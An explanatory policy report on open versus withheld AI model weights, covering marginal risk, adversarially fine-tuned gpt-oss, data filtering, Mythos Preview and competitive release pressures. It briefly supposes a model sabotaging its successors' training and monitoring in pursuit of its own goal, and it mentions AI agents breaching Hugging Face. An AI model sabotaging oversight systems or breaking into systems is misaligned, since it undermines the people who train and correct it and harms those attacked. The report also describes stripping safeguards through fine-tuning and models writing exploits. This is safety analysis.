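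Developers also depend more and more on these models for their own work. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. If a model regularly made subtle errors, whether by accident or in pursuit of a goal of its own, those errors could end up in the systems that train and monitor its successors.

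Many outside checks, including the EU's rules and the American review procedure, are designed for models that a company offers to someone else. They may not apply to a model that never leaves the company.

Published risk reports fill part of this gap. The public knows about Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release, because the company described it in its August report. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models of this kind. But the company writes these reports itself and decides what to leave out. It also removed evidence from METR's October assessment.

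Outside investigators can look at more than a company chooses to publish. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, investigated how the models behaved in the Hugging Face breach and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. Such investigations are most useful after something has gone wrong. To prevent the next breach, reviewers would need to examine the containment of internal tests before the tests start, and someone would need the power to delay any test that failed the review.

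Companies have published little about how they would deal with an escape. The website of the design firm ZURB reports that Guidelight AI Standards graded the published containment plans of five developers. OpenAI came first with three points out of five, mainly because it had paused some work and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta came last, and Guidelight found no evidence that Meta had a plan. These grades measure only what companies publish, so a developer with good private plans could still do badly. One reason companies publish so little, according to a lawyer interviewed by TechCrunch, is that a company that breaks a very specific promise may face a claim for deceptive marketing.

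## What do open weights give, and what do they risk?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the controls described so far. Many do so deliberately, and in July 2026 dozens of technology companies urged the US government not to restrict the practice. The letter they signed, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), presents open weights as good for competition, customers and even security, while accepting that they carry "real and distinct risks". The benefits are fairly easy to document, but the risks are harder to measure because they depend on what attackers could already do without the model.

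### What users gain

Users of a hosted model pay the price its developer sets, while users of an open model can run it themselves or choose the cheapest of several companies that offer it. Open-model users also avoid the cost of training, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts at about $6 million for Llama 2. The hardware to run the largest open models at full capacity can still cost millions of dollars, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). But the research organisation Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

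Privacy matters most to organisations such as hospitals and banks. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. It can also fine-tune the model on those records, which it might not be allowed to share with a provider.

Fine-tuning lets people adapt a model in ways its developer did not plan, such as improving its command of a less common language. It also lets them decide what the model should refuse to do, which the developer of a hosted model decides for everyone. But developers of open models usually cannot see how people use them, so they have less information for improving the next version.

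Some research is only possible without a provider's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who used language models to simulate human behaviour, including abusive speech, which most hosted models would have suppressed. For other work, such as tracing a bias to its source, researchers need the training data as well as the weights.

Open weights also reduce dependence on a few companies. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an article by a co-creator of an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 50 projects to build language models. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 23 build at least partly on an existing open-weight model.

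The June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models made this independence more attractive. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* cites a Politico report that the order had "unnerved" executives, who feared it would make American AI harder to sell abroad. A foreign company can keep a model it has downloaded, but it still relies on the developer for the next version and has to buy or rent hardware from a few suppliers.

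The letter's security argument is that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot.

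### What the developer gives up

People can remove an open model's safeguards, nobody can monitor all its users, and its developer cannot take it back. New evidence on each risk appeared in 2026.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2's safeguards as Z.ai published them. CAISI found that they allowed the model to help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models it used for comparison. Better refusals would have slowed unskilled criminals but made less difference to a skilled attacker, who could have removed them.

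Nobody sees most uses of open models, so it is difficult to say how often criminals use them. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. But an open-source agent can send its requests to a hosted model, so the attack is not clear evidence of harm from open weights.

The most worrying result, reported by Epoch AI in October, is that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. An attacker who works out which flaw the fix repairs can exploit it in the meantime.

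Z.ai cannot block such requests on downloaded copies, so Mozilla has to deliver its updates faster. But we cannot tell from the result how much danger Z.ai added by publishing the weights, because attackers may have been able to do the same with another model.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues call this added danger the marginal risk of open models. In an early study of biological weapons, Soice and colleagues asked small groups of students without scientific training to plan an attack using language models. They concluded that such models could make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but they did not measure the marginal risk, because they did not check how well the students would have done with only a search engine.

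Later studies tested whether language models add to what people can find on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a RAND experiment in which 45 participants planned attacks, some with the internet and a language model and others with only the internet. The plans of those with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI got a similar result with 100 participants. Because these studies tested models from 2024 or earlier and scored only written plans, they provide little evidence about the models of 2026 or about laboratory work. They show that a model can give alarming answers without adding much to what people could find elsewhere.

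Kapoor and colleagues divided the test into six steps and applied it to the automated search for software flaws. The table also shows what has changed since then.

| Step | Their answer in 2024 | What has changed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the threat and who is behind it | Hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws | Models also write working exploits |
| Estimate the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and they need only one good flaw | Hosted models can do the same work, but their providers can monitor it |
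| List the existing defences | Several layers of protection, bug bounties, and the same tools in defenders' hands | Some defenders get the strongest models before the public does |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers successfully using open models this way | GLM-5.3 wrote exploits cheaply in Epoch AI's tests |
| Ask how easily new defences could help | Defenders can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems | AI finds flaws faster than volunteers can fix them |
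| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them; the balance between attack and defence does not change much | The best hosted models are still ahead; the balance looks less stable |

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about faked sexual images of real people. Open image generators had made these images much easier to produce, had already harmed victims, and ran on ordinary phones and laptops.

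The marginal risk of open models that find software flaws has probably risen since then, but the size of the increase depends on the baseline. Compared with a world without AI, GLM-5.3 helps attackers a great deal. Compared with Fable 5, it mainly adds the kind of help that Fable 5's classifiers would block. Compared with GLM-5.2, which was already public, it adds only a few months of improvement.

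As with GPT-2, comparing each release only with the last one can hide a large total increase in danger. For example, if every new open model were 5% more dangerous than the one before, 15 releases would double the danger. Kapoor and colleagues add that their test does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### How dangerous could an attacker make gpt-oss?

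OpenAI considered both total and marginal risk before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI first asked whether an attacker could train the model further to reach the "High" level of the company's Preparedness Framework in biology or hacking. It then asked whether publication would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

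The experiment behind the answers was unusual because it tested the model after the kind of changes an attacker might make. Developers of open models had mostly reported how often the published version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they used OpenAI's best training methods to make private versions of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing, and trained them to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

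Training improved the biology version considerably, partly because it no longer refused. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on a test of practical knowledge and lower on the other internal tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High". On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the biology version did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

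The extra training hardly helped with hacking. No model, including o3, completed an attack on the simulated networks without hints. On puzzles from professional hacking competitions, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but making them on someone else's live system would attract attention.

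OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but did not reach "High" in either field, and these results contributed to its decision to publish. OpenAI was judging its own product, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The training data was limited and attackers might find better tools, so the study could have underestimated the risk. But the rival open models did not get the same extra training, so the study underestimated what they could do and made gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was.

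The altered gpt-oss could not get through a simulated network in 2025, but that reassuring result is now out of date, because GLM-5.3 wrote working browser exploits a year later. Testing open models without their safeguards is still useful, because attackers can use them that way.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

One way to make a model's safeguards harder to remove is to leave dangerous material out of its training data. OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss by roughly halving the amount of some biology data. This had little apparent effect, as gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model without the reduction.

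In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed such data much more thoroughly. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on ordinary text and others on filtered text. A simple program picked out every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". These made up about 8% of the documents in the main part of training. The strictest filter discarded them all. A milder one sent those from the last part of training to a classifier and kept the ones the classifier judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

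The filtered models scored much lower on tests of dangerous biology, and in one of the two test formats they did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge did not drop. More importantly, it was hard to retrain them in dangerous biology. Earlier safeguards had failed after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. The filtering held up for up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) from texts about dangerous biology. It also held up under harmless fine-tuning, which quickly undid one of the best earlier safeguards.

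That is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two processors. An attacker with the budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined could run many more steps. The models were also small, and multiple-choice questions about biology do not measure the ability to make a weapon.

A filtered model can still use facts that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. Another safeguard, which disrupts the way a model processes dangerous topics, helped prevent this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model. A more capable model, though, could help that person understand and combine several passages.

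Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave papers on making viruses more infectious out of the training data and still have a model that is good at most other things, but a model that is good at programming is likely to pick up some hacking skills anyway.

### How far behind are open models?

The time lag between the best closed models and the best open ones roughly measures how long a company can delay the public's access to similar capabilities by withholding a model.

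The latest measurement of hacking ability is from 16 October 2026, when Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of cyber abilities, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That was before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview on this measure. Epoch AI found a smaller gap in general ability, which averaged four months between January and May 2026, compared with around three months in October 2025.

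In July, the UK AI Security Institute measured how far GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, trailed closed models at hacking. On short tasks, it roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI also likened GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to those of Opus 4.6, but added in its full assessment that the strongest closed American models were significantly better.

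A model can look better on one test than it is overall. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws, beating both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of writing exploits, it came third behind those two.

Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform in general. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost half. Developers may, knowingly or not, prepare their models for the public tests. Another possible explanation is that the private testers ran the open models through outside companies, which may have hosted them badly. If so, the true gap is smaller than the private tests suggest.

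### What does the delay buy?

The following calculation illustrates what defenders can do with this time, but it is not a forecast. Suppose that a new closed model finds 5,087 flaws, the number Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by November, and that defenders immediately start fixing 26 a week, roughly the rate between September and November.

| Time until an open model catches up | Flaws fixed by then | Share of the 5,087 |
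|---|---|---|
| 4 months (17 weeks) | 442 | 9% |
| 6 months (26 weeks) | 676 | 13% |
| 7 months (30 weeks) | 780 | 15% |
| 12 months (52 weeks) | 1,352 | 27% |

With the measured gap of six to seven months, maintainers would fix about one flaw in seven before attackers could download a similar model. Even if the real gap is twice as long as public tests show, maintainers would fix less than a third of the flaws in that time.

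The real share could be higher. If half of the reports need no fix, the share for six to seven months rises to between 27% and 31%. Maintainers may also fix the most dangerous flaws first, which would remove a larger share of the risk than of the flaws. Companies that repair their own code work much faster than volunteers.

However, Epoch AI's Firefox result suggests that publishing a fix can help attackers until users install it. An open model might also find flaws that the closed one missed.

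In this calculation, doubling the rate of repair helps as much as doubling the delay. A company that withholds a model can do little about how quickly competitors catch up, but it can pay for more people to write and test fixes.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, explains that American companies have concentrated on expensive leading models. China has less access to advanced chips and has favoured open development and rapid use of AI throughout its economy. Webster adds that open releases bring Chinese start-ups attention, investment and staff. A company with few chips also has trouble serving millions of customers while training its next model, and people who download a model supply the chips to run it.

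The argument became urgent on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day the model had overtaken Fable 5 at the top of a ranking for designing web pages. Reports soon followed that some officials in the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models.

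The companies' letter of 24 July responded to this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, and PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counts 77 organisations. The letter argues that closed models are not automatically safe, since intruders can break into them and outsiders cannot see their faults, and that if the world relied on a few of them, each would be a single point of failure. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign.

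Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worried most that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States. He thought this risk didn't depend on whether the weights were public, since the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army.

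Amodei's second worry was misuse, where he thought open models might well be riskier than closed ones. But banning American companies from using open models would not help, because legitimate American companies are unlikely to be the attackers. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

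He agreed with the letter that open models increase competition and give customers more control, but rejected its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case.

Amodei's argument against a ban is convincing on misuse, since a criminal abroad can download Kimi K3 whether or not an American bank is allowed to use it. His testing proposal is harder to carry out. Testers would have to examine altered versions of each open model, as Wallace and colleagues did, and finish before publication. Amodei acknowledges that the tests would work only if China took part, which he thinks possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

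Supporters of restrictions worry about more than misuse. In August, CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, pointed to CAISI's finding that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. It also objected that Chinese developers use smuggled chips and distil American models, and that their free models are displacing American open-source developers. Restrictions could help with this displacement. But Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules which penalise open models in general would leave leadership in them to other countries.

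### Will China keep publishing?

The Chinese government may restrict open models before the American one does. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that in July China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. One option was to stop them from publishing the models at all. *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a technology policy specialist, who thought that China might come to consider models as capable as Mythos too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.

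Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster thinks the many people who took this as a promise to keep publishing read too much into one line, because Xi also called for security and control in the same speech. In Webster's view, Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. The government could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 and did not, so it presumably considered the risk acceptable.

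Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this. The most capable models need expensive hardware, and anyone using one to organise a protest would still have to reach people on platforms the state watches closely. He finds it more plausible that Beijing would act if open models became a serious cyber threat to China.

On 16 October China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, says that China would prohibit the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) says the controls would also target the country's top-ranked models. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights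 Go Public* (2026), the draft would also restrict tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Z.ai hesitated over GLM-5.3 because of the model's skill at discovering them.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying some models abroad but not access through an API. The American order against Anthropic, by contrast, treated remote use as an export. If China adopts the draft, its companies may find it easier to sell foreigners hosted access than to give them the weights.

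CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in response later that month, treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. Governments that have built their national language models on Chinese weights could keep using the versions they have. Without new releases, they would have to build on another open model, train their own, or pay for hosted access.

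## Are models withheld for safety or for competitive advantage?

Chinese start-ups publish weights partly because it brings them attention and investment, and American companies may withhold theirs partly to protect their sales. A company that hides how it built a model hides it from both criminals and competitors, so outsiders can't tell from the secrecy which group the company is worried about. The company's stated reasons are weak evidence of its motive, because citing public safety makes it look better than citing commercial interests.

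What a company does tells outsiders more. The table suggests five things to look at.

| What to look at | Expected if danger is the reason | Expected if competition is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | The company gives up sales it could have made | It sells access while hiding how the model works |
| Evidence | It publishes results that show the danger | It asserts a danger, or mentions none |
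| Outside checks | Independent testers examine the model and publish what they find | Outsiders have to trust the company |
| End of the restriction | The company names the safeguard or event that would end it | It names nothing |
| What it withholds | Only the part that could do harm | Anything that would help a competitor |

A company can also pass these tests even if safety isn't its motive. It may give up sales that it lacked the computing capacity to serve, and evidence that a model has a frightening ability is also advertising for it.

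### GPT-4's missing details

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training method and how OpenAI built the training dataset. The company cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons.

In Fortune, Kahn (2023) reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed the company's secrecy mainly to competition and said that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable. In *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a clip that Stanford eCorner published six weeks later, an interviewer asked him whether safety or money had driven OpenAI to stop publishing its models. Sutskever replied that AI was not yet capable enough for safety to be the driver and that the field was "in the competitive phase". His answers are unusually good evidence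 of motive because the safety explanation would have been more flattering.

OpenAI's conduct fits his account. It sold GPT-4 to subscribers and businesses straight away, so it lost no sales by keeping details secret, and it did not say what would lead it to release them. Some of those details, such as how many chips it used, had little to do with misuse but would help another company plan a training run.

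The safety argument for withholding technical details is that careless developers would otherwise build similar models sooner. That may be true, but those developers are also competitors, so secrecy could also protect a commercial advantage. OpenAI was more open about the risks. It published a long description of them, released software for testing models, and promised to share further technical details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh the reasons for secrecy against the scientific value of openness.

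### AlphaFold 3 and its code

In May 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules, including possible drugs. Nature published the paper without the code. Scientists could use the model for free on a website, but only for non-commercial work and at most ten predictions a day.

According to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. He and other scientists protested in a letter that more than 650 people endorsed. They could not check one of the paper's central claims because the website did not accept new drug-like molecules. DeepMind had supplied pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, but the scientists expected it would take months to turn that into working software.

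Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, answered that the journal considers many factors, including biosecurity, when it allows authors to withhold code. According to an opinion article in Undark, DeepMind had instead cited its commercial interests, in particular those of Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs.

DeepMind had also studied the biosecurity risk and found little. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) say in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that the company consulted more than 50 experts while developing the AlphaFold models. It concluded that AlphaFold 3 could "be safely released" and did not materially raise the risk compared with similar tools already available. This does not quite prove that publishing the code was safe, because the assessment accompanied the launch of a website where DeepMind was also trying out ways to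 screen requests, and a downloaded program has no such screening.

Within days of the protest, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it did so that November. According to part of Nature's report, reprinted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academic scientists could get the weights, on request. Vetting applicants might keep out a few dangerous people. The ban on commercial use is harder to explain by biosecurity, since drug companies are unlikely to engage in bioterrorism and are likely to compete with Isomorphic.

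Isomorphic has since become more secretive. In February 2026 it announced a stronger system for drug discovery, IsoDDE, in a 27-page report that explains little about how it works. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the company's president, Max Jaderberg, attributes the system to a combination of computing, data and algorithms. The article says Isomorphic has no plans to reveal the details. This time Isomorphic published the report itself, so scientists could not appeal to a journal's code policy.

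### Was Mythos Preview mostly marketing?

When Anthropic decided in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to the partners in Project Glasswing, it drew the same suspicion as OpenAI had over GPT-2. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus called the pattern "scare, hype, release" and pointed out that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement now work at Anthropic. Schneier (2026) argued in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that many smaller models were just as capable. Other critics asked why Anthropic needed a glossy website if it only wanted to warn defenders, since it could have approached them discreetly.

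Anthropic's argument for withholding the model depends on it being better at hacking than publicly available models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested this for the security company AISLE by isolating the code relevant to two flaws that Anthropic had publicised and showing it to small, cheap models.

All eight models found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest, which uses 3.6 billion weights at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder. One model worked out the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and a third classified the code as secure.

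The models had a lot of help. They had to find each flaw only in a short extract, not among hundreds of thousands of files, and the OpenBSD prompt specified which calculation to consider. In a follow-up test, Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Three reported a flaw every time, and only one never did. A tool like that would overwhelm maintainers with false alarms. Fort replies that a good system can narrow the search beforehand and remove the false alarms afterwards, so the system matters more than the model.

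Semgrep, another security company, ran a more realistic test, which a security specialist describes in the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. Semgrep gave models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the right files and ordinary programming tools, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and most attempts failed even when Semgrep pointed to the exact function. The essay also notes that AISLE sells a product for finding flaws and that Schneier, who cited AISLE's results, apparently advises the company.

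Fort did not test whether the cheap models could build a working attack, which is where Mythos Preview's advantage seems largest. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw left room for only about 304, so Mythos Preview split the instructions across 15 requests. When Fort described the problem to the cheap models, none proposed this, though several suggested other, untested solutions. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, despite its sceptical title, also reports that Mythos Preview may have an edge in building attacks.

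A stronger objection is that anyone could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found comparable to Mythos, as Schneier (2026) pointed out in May in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. AISI describes both models' results as some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. However, on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the part of Chrome that runs web programs, Mythos Preview took full control with 16 to 18 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 with one or two.

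Anthropic seems to have been right that Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous, at least in its ability to turn flaws into attacks, though much of the flaw-finding could be done without it, as critics said. Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" after its scan of his program found one minor flaw. But curl is a small target that other AI tools had already searched thoroughly, and Mozilla had a very different experience with Firefox.

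Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create excitement, but that Anthropic's caution was justified. He also checked one of Anthropic's claims: he found the OpenBSD fix and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a business analysis, also accepted the case for a cautious release.

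### What did the restriction cost Anthropic?

Anthropic may not have been able to sell its best model widely during the nine weeks it withheld it from the public, so the decision may have been less of a sacrifice than it seems. In a draft announcement published by accident and quoted by The Information, Anthropic described the model as "very expensive" to run and said it had to become "much more efficient" before a general release. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that month that demand for Claude had stretched its infrastructure.

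Prices fit this explanation too. WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, gives the Glasswing price as $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. Fable 5, the public version released in June, cost $10 and $50. The 60% lower price suggests that the model had become cheaper to run by then, although companies do not have to base prices on cost. The safeguards had improved over the same weeks, so the timing cannot show whether Anthropic was waiting for lower running costs or better safeguards.

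Anthropic's gifts to defenders were useful but small for a company of its size. The Information puts its annualized sales at $19 billion after the first two months of 2026. The $100 million in free use it offered partners equals about two days of sales at that rate, and probably cost the company less than the list price to provide.

Anthropic does better on the other tests. It published detailed evidence, let a government institute test the model, and said at the start that a wider release would need better safeguards. In June it mostly withheld dangerous answers while selling the model's other abilities. *Behold Mythos!* notes that the size, design and training methods of both versions remained secret. Anthropic had the same commercial reasons for keeping those secret as any other developer.

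Outside checking was weaker at first because Glasswing partners had to keep what they learned confidential. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that after Anthropic changed the rule, partners could share findings with other companies, regulators and the public. Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed protects users, but a general duty of confidentiality made it harder for partners to say publicly whether the model worked well.

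Critics also accused Anthropic of favouring large companies. Amazon and Google, which supply it with computing power, were among the launch partners. They run much of the internet, so any serious defence programme would probably have included them. The omission of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, is harder to defend. *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a post on the blog of the software company SoftwareSeni, reports that weeks of negotiation followed because no European law obliges a company to give the agency access.

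Supporters answer that the programme also benefits people outside it. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, a launch partner, presents the programme as a way to give volunteer maintainers tools they lacked. Anthropic also added about 150 organisations in June, which reduced the favouritism but did not remove it, since Anthropic still chose which ones to add.

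### When one rule serves both motives

None of the five tests can show whether one restriction on Fable 5 was for safety or for competitive advantage. According to the model's system card, quoted by Willison, Anthropic had limited how well Fable 5 helped with building leading language models. The company feared that AI was speeding up AI development. But its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, so the limit protected Anthropic from competitors as well as protecting the public from a faster race.

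Anthropic also hid this restriction from the people it affected. Fable 5 notified users when it sent a biology question to a weaker model, but a researcher asking about chip design would have got a worse answer without knowing it. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Anthropic backed down after researchers protested widely.

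Anthropic's risk reports have a similar problem, because its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows it to redact passages to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons. Since July the company has had to disclose each redaction and try to justify it briefly, but readers can't judge the justification without seeing the passage. Outside reviewers with the full text can judge it, which is a good reason to require outside review more often than the policy does.

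A company's conduct can help narrow down its motives for restricting a model, but it isn't enough to establish whether Anthropic would still have held back Mythos Preview if it had had ample computing power and no use for the publicity. Answering that would require internal documents, which the public rarely sees. One that did become public is a 2022 email in which Altman proposed releasing a model partly to discourage competitors, so competitive advantage can also be a reason to release a model.

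A company's motive for withholding a model makes no difference to someone who would otherwise be attacked with it. Motive matters more for predicting what the company will do next. A company that withholds a model for profit will probably release it once that becomes more profitable, even if the model is still dangerous.

### Why a careful company may release anyway

Competition can push a company to release a model even if its managers would rather wait. Suppose two companies have each built a model that needs six more months of safety work. In this example, with invented numbers, each company earns 6 points if both wait. A company that releases early while the other waits takes 4 points of business from its competitor. For each early release, both companies also lose 3 points through accidents and lost public trust.

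| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A releases early** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B waits, A gets 7 points by releasing and 6 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 0 by releasing and −1 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing in either case. B faces the same choice, so both release and get 0, although each would get 6 if both waited. This is a collective-action problem. The result is worse than the scores in the table because they leave out harm to everyone else.

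Two changes would make waiting sensible. If each company could see what the other was doing and promised to wait only as long as the other did, A would get 6 points for waiting and 0 for releasing. If A were so far ahead that B had nothing to release, A could wait without losing business.

Under its current policy, Anthropic no longer promises to meet its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It does promise to delay in two situations, but only for models that cross its threshold for automated research.

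If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may stop waiting if it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a serious effort to copy any much better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at a similar or lower cost, but does not promise to delay while it does so.

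These commitments leave out the most dangerous case, in which competitors are close behind and careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause, and it has clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The commitment that covers a clear lead may not apply often, since Amodei says the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also decides whether its evidence about competitors is strong enough, and those competitors keep their best models secret.

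The policy does make it harder to use competitors as an excuse. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic wants to proceed partly because competitors would create the danger anyway, it must publish a comparison with them and describe what it did to warn the public. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report in addition to executives.

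An Anthropic employee defends the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that the company might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but the employee concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding. A conditional promise is more honest if the company would have broken an unconditional one, but it is also easier to escape, because the company can always cite a competitor's behaviour.

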